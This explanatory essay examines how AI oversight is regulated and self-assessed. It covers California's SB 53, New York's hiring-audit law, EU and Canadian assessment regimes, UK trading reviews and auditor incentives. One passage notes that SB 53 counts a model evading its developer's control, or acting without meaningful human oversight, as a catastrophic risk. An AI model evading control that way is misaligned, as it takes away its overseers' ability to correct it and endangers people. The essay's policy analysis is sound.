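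Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires official authorisation before a car can legally count as self-driving. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. The Act thus defines self-driving by the absence of direct human control. It also requires the government to set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Reed and colleagues say the scheme includes what is effectively a driving test for the vehicle, as well as certification of the companies that operate such vehicles.

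A company also has to take responsibility for how an authorised car drives. If the car has a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over when the car signals, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drove itself. This should make it harder to turn the user-in-charge into one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

British officials will still depend heavily on the manufacturer's own tests, because nobody else has driven the car for millions of kilometres. They can refuse authorisation if the evidence is weak, whereas the American federal regulator can usually act only after the cars are on the road. Prior approval may delay a car that would have been safer than the drivers it replaced. The British government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, after smaller passenger pilots.

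### Safety frameworks for frontier developers

Under the EU's high-risk rules, the law sets the requirements and providers often check their own compliance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers of the most advanced AI models more say in how they are judged, because they also write much of the standard.

The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it will reduce that risk and how it uses outside evaluators. It must then follow the framework, review it at least once a year and publish an assessment before releasing a new model. It must generally report a critical safety incident within 15 days. California's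 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But the law doesn't specify what kind of oversight developers must use to prevent this. One developer could promise that a person will approve every change an AI agent makes to its own training code, another could promise automated monitoring instead, and each would have to keep only its own promise.

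This flexibility is useful because a detailed rule could be out of date within months. But it also allows developers to write vague frameworks, and breaches of these are harder to catch than breaches of precise commitments. SB 53 reduces the problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover and by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

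Illinois will add third-party assessment in 2028, when annual independent audits of large frontier developers begin. Its law is the first in any state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether staff reviewed the agent's changes or approved them in a few seconds each. But if the auditor only checks whether a developer keeps the promises in its framework, a developer that promised very little could still pass.

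## Criticisms of self-assessment and the evidence

Most of these laws and questionnaires let the organisation that makes or uses an AI system judge whether its own oversight is good enough. Critics have attacked this arrangement since the EU published its first assessment list in 2019. There is now some evidence on their objections, from New York employers, Canadian government departments, British trading firms and the large AI developers. It is patchy, and little of it measures oversight directly.

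### Conflict of interest

The manager who fills in a questionnaire for a benefits office may also have set the officials' daily targets. If officials have too little time for each file, a manager who answers honestly has to admit a mistake and then find money for more staff. Manheim and Homewood point out that companies have reasons to hide their failures, or at least not to look very hard for them. Not looking is probably the greater temptation, because an office that never rechecks its refusals can truthfully report that it knows of no wrongful ones.

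Defenders reply that organisations bear the losses from their own failures and therefore want to find them early. This is fairly convincing for a trading firm, which can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. It is much less convincing for the benefits office, because a wrongful refusal costs the claimant the rent and saves the office money. A regulator with few staff should worry most about self-assessments by organisations whose mistakes cause losses for other people.

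### Yes-or-no questions

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) criticises the EU's Assessment List because most of its questions need only a yes or a no. An office that trains its officials for an hour and one that trains them for two weeks can both answer yes to the question about training. The paper also criticises the list for lacking quantitative measures of qualities such as fairness and for giving organisations little advice on what to do about a bad answer.

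One defence of the list is that nobody knows where to set the thresholds. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 63 publications to find ways to score AI systems on the EU's seven requirements. It found a range of established measures for fairness but much less work on the other six, including human oversight. A pass mark chosen on so little evidence would be arbitrary, and companies would aim for it.

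An organisation can still set its own threshold and defend it. Zhou and Chen propose borrowing the "assurance case" from industries such as aviation, where a team backs each claim about a system with evidence that others can check. The benefits office might claim that its officials notice when the software misreads a claimant's income, and cite a trial in which they caught 45 of 50 planted misreadings. An outside expert could then argue that 45 is too few, or that the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones. Zhou and Chen applied their method to a system that shortlists job applicants, and showed that a team can build such an argument, but they didn't establish that the hiring became fairer.

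### Claims that outsiders can't check

The "safety-washing" that Manheim and Homewood criticize, publicity that makes a system look safer than it is, also affects honest companies. If customers can't tell a careful company's oversight from a rival's empty claims, the careful company gets little in return for what it spends on oversight, and over time this gives it a reason to spend less.

McCormack and Bendechache report a similar criticism of the draft AI Act, which left businesses to assess themselves without giving them criteria. The final Act partly addresses this by letting authorities demand a provider's documents and impose fines. But this helps only if an authority asks for the documents and has staff who can understand them.

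Outside assessors don't necessarily have more access to an AI system than the company does. Most employers that use AI hiring tools rent them from a vendor. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's hiring law, points out that typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the model. An auditor in that position may just repeat the vendor's account, and readers will probably trust it more because an auditor signed it.

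### Responsibility in the supply chain

Self-assessment usually leaves responsibility with one company. As Reed and colleagues argue, that company may never hear about weaknesses its suppliers have found, and the suppliers don't know how it will use the system. All of them could answer a questionnaire honestly and still miss the same danger.

Still, the organisation that uses AI for a decision could have chosen not to, which is a good reason to hold it responsible. Reed and colleagues agree that it should remain the main responsible party, but they want regulators to hold its suppliers responsible too, according to what each knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would probably add to the duties of Microsoft and other companies that sell AI services.

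A questionnaire could reflect this by making "no" and "our supplier won't tell us" separate answers. If the benefits office asks its supplier for a list of known faults and gets no answer, that is worth recording, and it may be a reason to buy from somebody else.

### Ethics in place of law

Fanny Hidvegi represented the digital rights group Access Now on the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 Guidelines. She co-wrote Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, which supported the expert group's values but called the Guidelines only a first step. The Commission had given business a majority in the group and civil society only a handful of seats. Access Now worried that a focus on ethics would distract from the goal of enforceable law. The expert group described its assessment list as an occasion for reflection rather than a set of boxes to tick. Access Now answered that reflection should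 come after an organisation has ticked every box for legal and human rights compliance.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, went further and called the result "ethics washing". He complained that the group had watered down its "red lines", the uses of AI it would have ruled out.

The EU did pass a law, the AI Act, five years after the Guidelines. It bans some uses of AI and turns much of the Guidelines into legal duties, so the voluntary work didn't prevent legislation and probably made it easier to write. But many of the people affected have faced the delay that critics feared. The high-risk duties for benefits software start in December 2027, more than eight and a half years after the Guidelines. Missing technical standards explain part of that delay, and nobody can know whether a law would have come sooner without the Guidelines.

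### Why oversight is hard to assess from inside

Tests of human oversight are less repeatable than tests of a brake's response time, because people's performance changes with their workload, the time of day and how often the software has been right lately. Oversight failures also leave few traces. When an official misses a wrongful refusal, the log shows an ordinary signature. Asking the official doesn't help much either, since people who have stopped paying attention often don't realize it.

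The AI Act's use of psychological terms adds to the difficulty. In their paper on testing compliance with oversight rules, Langer and colleagues ask how anyone would establish that an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias or understands a system's limits well enough. Fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once, so two honest assessors may disagree about whether an overseer missed anything. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify whatever oversight it had as the best possible in hindsight.

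### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether oversight complies with the law. In one, an assessor with a checklist would ask much the same questions as those in the EU's Assessment List, such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This takes few resources, and a missing item is useful to know about, because an office with no way to stop its software has a problem however good its officials are.

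A fully ticked checklist shows only that a process exists. Langer and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write a complete checklist, because there is always another item to add, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the assessment, or whether evidence of a problem should trigger a new one.

The alternative is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count how many bad outputs the overseers catch and correct. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving different groups different explanations of the same output. Such tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require people who know how to run experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. A software update or a change of staff could require a new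 test.

Even a simple test takes a long time. Suppose a benefits office plants one error in every 100 files, and each official handles 20 files a day. Each official then meets one planted error a week. After 20 weeks, an official who has caught 16 out of 20 has a measured success rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. With 25 officials, the office would have 500 planted errors in the same period, and an 80% result would narrow the range to about 76% to 83%. But that is an average, so an individual official could still be catching almost nothing. The supplier may also have updated the software several times in those 20 weeks.

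Tests can overstate how well overseers perform too, because people who know about a test tend to try harder and planted errors are often more obvious than real ones. The office must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a claimant.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. It would be safer to base that decision on the stakes. Under their rule, an organisation that ticks every box would never run a test, even if its overseers weren't paying attention. Organisations could instead use a checklist for every system and add tests wherever preventing serious harm depends on a person noticing a mistake. For an automatic brake, the money is better spent on testing the machine.

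### New York's hiring law

Some of the best evidence on what companies do when they judge their own position comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has prohibited employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

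An independent auditor does the audit, but each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Under DCWP's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that weights the tool's score at 40%, the interview at 45% and references at 15% is outside the law. Another employer can use the same software with different weights and be covered. An employer can avoid the audit by claiming that people influence the decision more than the tool does, and the law provides no formal way to challenge this claim. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, the same claim would not exempt a high-risk system.

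For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents in October and November 2023. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools didn't qualify or put the report where nobody could find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' e-mails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply, so the law had some effect. The sample came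 mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old.

The published audit results looked suspiciously good. Each audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. American discrimination practice treats a ratio below 0.8 between those rates as a warning sign, so if a tool selects 50% of men, it should select at least 40% of women. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business told a companion study's researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

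Those clients may have been acting on legal advice. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't violate it. But publishing one gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring a federal discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines.

Missing data can also make a published audit look better than it should. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. If all 200 were women, the tool selected 220 of 600 women, and the ratio falls to 0.73. That is the extreme case, but *Auditing the Audits* found that tools with published audits could often be below 0.8 once the missing data is taken into account.

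*Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. This finding covers the law's early period, and enforcement remained poor for at least another year.

New York's state comptroller examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

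DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and now has more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In August, City & State (2026) reported the comptroller's finding that New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its own agencies use.

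### Canada's published assessments

Canadian departments must publish their algorithmic impact assessments, but soon after the rules took effect only one had appeared, submitted by the Treasury Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada told Parliament in *CIMM* (2023) that it had published seven by December 2023. Nearly half of all published assessments cover that department's systems, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

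As in New York, there is no list of all the systems that should have an assessment, so nobody can calculate what share of them have one. A department with a large share of the assessments may automate more than others, or it may follow the rules better.

Some evidence suggests that the quality of the assessments has improved. IT departments often wrote the early ones without much knowledge of law or of the people affected. Officials told World Privacy Forum that the results got better when lawyers and subject specialists joined in. This is plausible, though the officials help to run the process they were judging. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, an internal government review by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the remaining challenges. If an assessment is published after launch, outsiders see it too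 late to object. According to the Government of Canada, peer reviewers examine the assessment and its supporting documents. They could easily approve a well-written account of oversight that officials don't have time to carry out.

### Trading firms in Britain

Self-assessment has worked better in algorithmic trading, where firms must assess their own controls and know that the regulator may ask to see the assessment. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. The regulator read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting evidence, asked for data, and met with firms about the weak points.

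The self-assessments were better than those in the regulator's 2018 review, and all ten firms had adequate automatic controls on orders before they reached the market. But some firms had skipped entire requirements, such as those on outsourced IT and on training compliance staff. At some, the compliance staff didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. A firm will find this hard to discover by itself, because the people who should notice the gap lack the knowledge to do so.

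According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator gave every firm individual feedback and required two to give attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm has done what the regulator asked. An attestation is another form of self-assessment, but the firm makes it to a regulator that has already found a problem. The FCA hadn't made any further data requests by September 2025, though that was only weeks after it published the review.

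The review covered only ten firms, and it doesn't show that firms with better self-assessments have fewer trading accidents. It does suggest that firms assess themselves more carefully when someone competent is likely to read the result.

### Promises by AI developers

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as safety testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The companies averaged only a little over half of the available points, although OpenAI reached 83%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

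A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero, so the low figure partly measures secrecy. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but the public can't distinguish it from neglect, which is the same problem the Cornell students had with employers.

Developers can also argue about when a promise applies. Google had promised to publish safety reports for significant new models. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental" and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. Whether that broke the promise depends on whether an experimental release counts, which Google decided for itself. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives the state a way to challenge some of these interpretations.

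### Failures of assessment and failures of enforcement

Several of these failures had causes other than self-assessment, though critics sometimes treat all of them as proof that it doesn't work. For example, DCWP found one problem in documents where the comptroller found at least 17. The information was already public, so a longer questionnaire for employers wouldn't have helped.

| What went wrong | Main cause | What would help |
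|---|---|---|
| Employers decided without explanation that the New York law didn't cover them | The law's design | A registered statement of reasons |
| Employers paid for audits and didn't publish them | Concealment, which the law's design encouraged | Auditors sending results directly to the authority |
| DCWP missed most of the potential problems in published audits | Enforcement | Trained staff who follow a written procedure |
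| Trading firms skipped requirements | Self-assessment | Outside review and feedback from the regulator |
| Canadian IT staff assessed legal and social effects alone | Self-assessment | A team with mixed expertise |

Only the last two are failures of self-assessment in the narrow sense, and both look fairly easy to fix. The failures in New York are more worrying for the EU, because providers there can also decide for themselves that a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules. But they have to register the system and write down their reasons, so an authority knows which systems to check.

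### What self-assessment does well

Outside reviewers are scarce. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems that affect people's rights, and a reviewer needs two weeks for each. One reviewer could examine about 22 systems in a working year, so reviewing them all every year would take around 450 people with unusual skills. Without self-assessment, most of those systems would probably get no assessment, especially the small ones that departments build in-house.

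Staff also know things that an outside assessor would take weeks to learn, such as which warning everyone dismisses, and they can ask questions while the answers are still easy to act on. Before any car contained the SMIRK emergency brake, its developers considered how drivers would know whether the system was ready. If an outside assessor had raised the same point shortly before sale, the developers would have had to redesign the dashboard.

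A self-assessment can be useful even if the organisation's own verdict is not trustworthy. A benefits office can learn a lot from a questionnaire it fills in for its own use, and an authority can use the same document to decide what to ask first. The problem arises when the office cites the completed questionnaire as proof that its oversight works.

### Auditors and who pays them

Although third-party assessment takes the verdict out of the organisation's direct control, an auditor whom the organisation chooses and pays has a reason to please it. New York's law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but they may still want to be hired again the next year.

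Auditors' reports can depend heavily on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some plants kept this arrangement. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

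An AI regulator could copy most of this by charging companies a fee, choosing their auditors and repeating a share of the audits. Oversight is harder to measure than smoke, so the auditors would need a way to measure it, such as a set of planted errors that the company hasn't seen. They would also need access to both the vendor's system and the customer's. Even auditors whom the company pays can be useful alongside an active regulator. The FCA found that external reviews of trading firms' self-assessments often led to recommendations, which the firms then tracked to completion.

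### Publication, spot checks, incident reports and liability

Publication lets people outside the company find what it and the regulator missed, as the comptroller's staff did in New York. It also penalizes companies for frank reports if those reports become evidence in court. A legislature could bar the use of published audits as evidence against the companies that publish them, but applicants who had suffered discrimination would then lose some of their best evidence. A better compromise might be to publish a short summary in a central register and send the full results to the regulator. Companies that consider themselves exempt should have to register too and give their reasons. That would largely end null compliance, because a missing entry would mean a company either has no such tool or is breaking the law.

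Spot checks don't need to reach everyone, but they must be frequent enough to deter violations. New York's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the chance of being caught in a year is 1%, the expected fine is at most $5,475. An employer whose audit would cost $20,000 would save money by ignoring the law unless the chance of being caught was above about 3.7%. To check human oversight, an inspector could arrive unannounced, watch officials handle real files for a day and compare the time they take with what the office wrote in its assessment. This would cost less than an experiment and quickly expose four-second reviews.

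Incident reports help with harms that somebody notices. Manheim and Homewood think a company's safety culture largely determines whether its staff report problems honestly, and that outside audits may be needed to confirm that they do. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI could collect near misses, such as an official almost signing a wrongful refusal, but it would miss refusals that nobody recognises as wrong.

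Liability doesn't depend on an inspection, but victims have to know that the software caused the harm and prove it, which is difficult for a rejected job applicant. Under new EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The rules cover injury and damaged property, so they could help a pedestrian hit by a car whose brakes failed, but they don't cover a claimant's lost rent.

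Liability can also discourage honest self-assessment. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility generally depends on whether a company could have foreseen a risk and what it did to prevent it. A company that writes "our reviewers miss 40% of errors" has shown that it foresaw the problem, so a cautious lawyer may advise it not to measure how many errors its reviewers miss. Courts and legislators could reverse that incentive by treating the failure to test as negligence when a company relies on people to catch serious mistakes.
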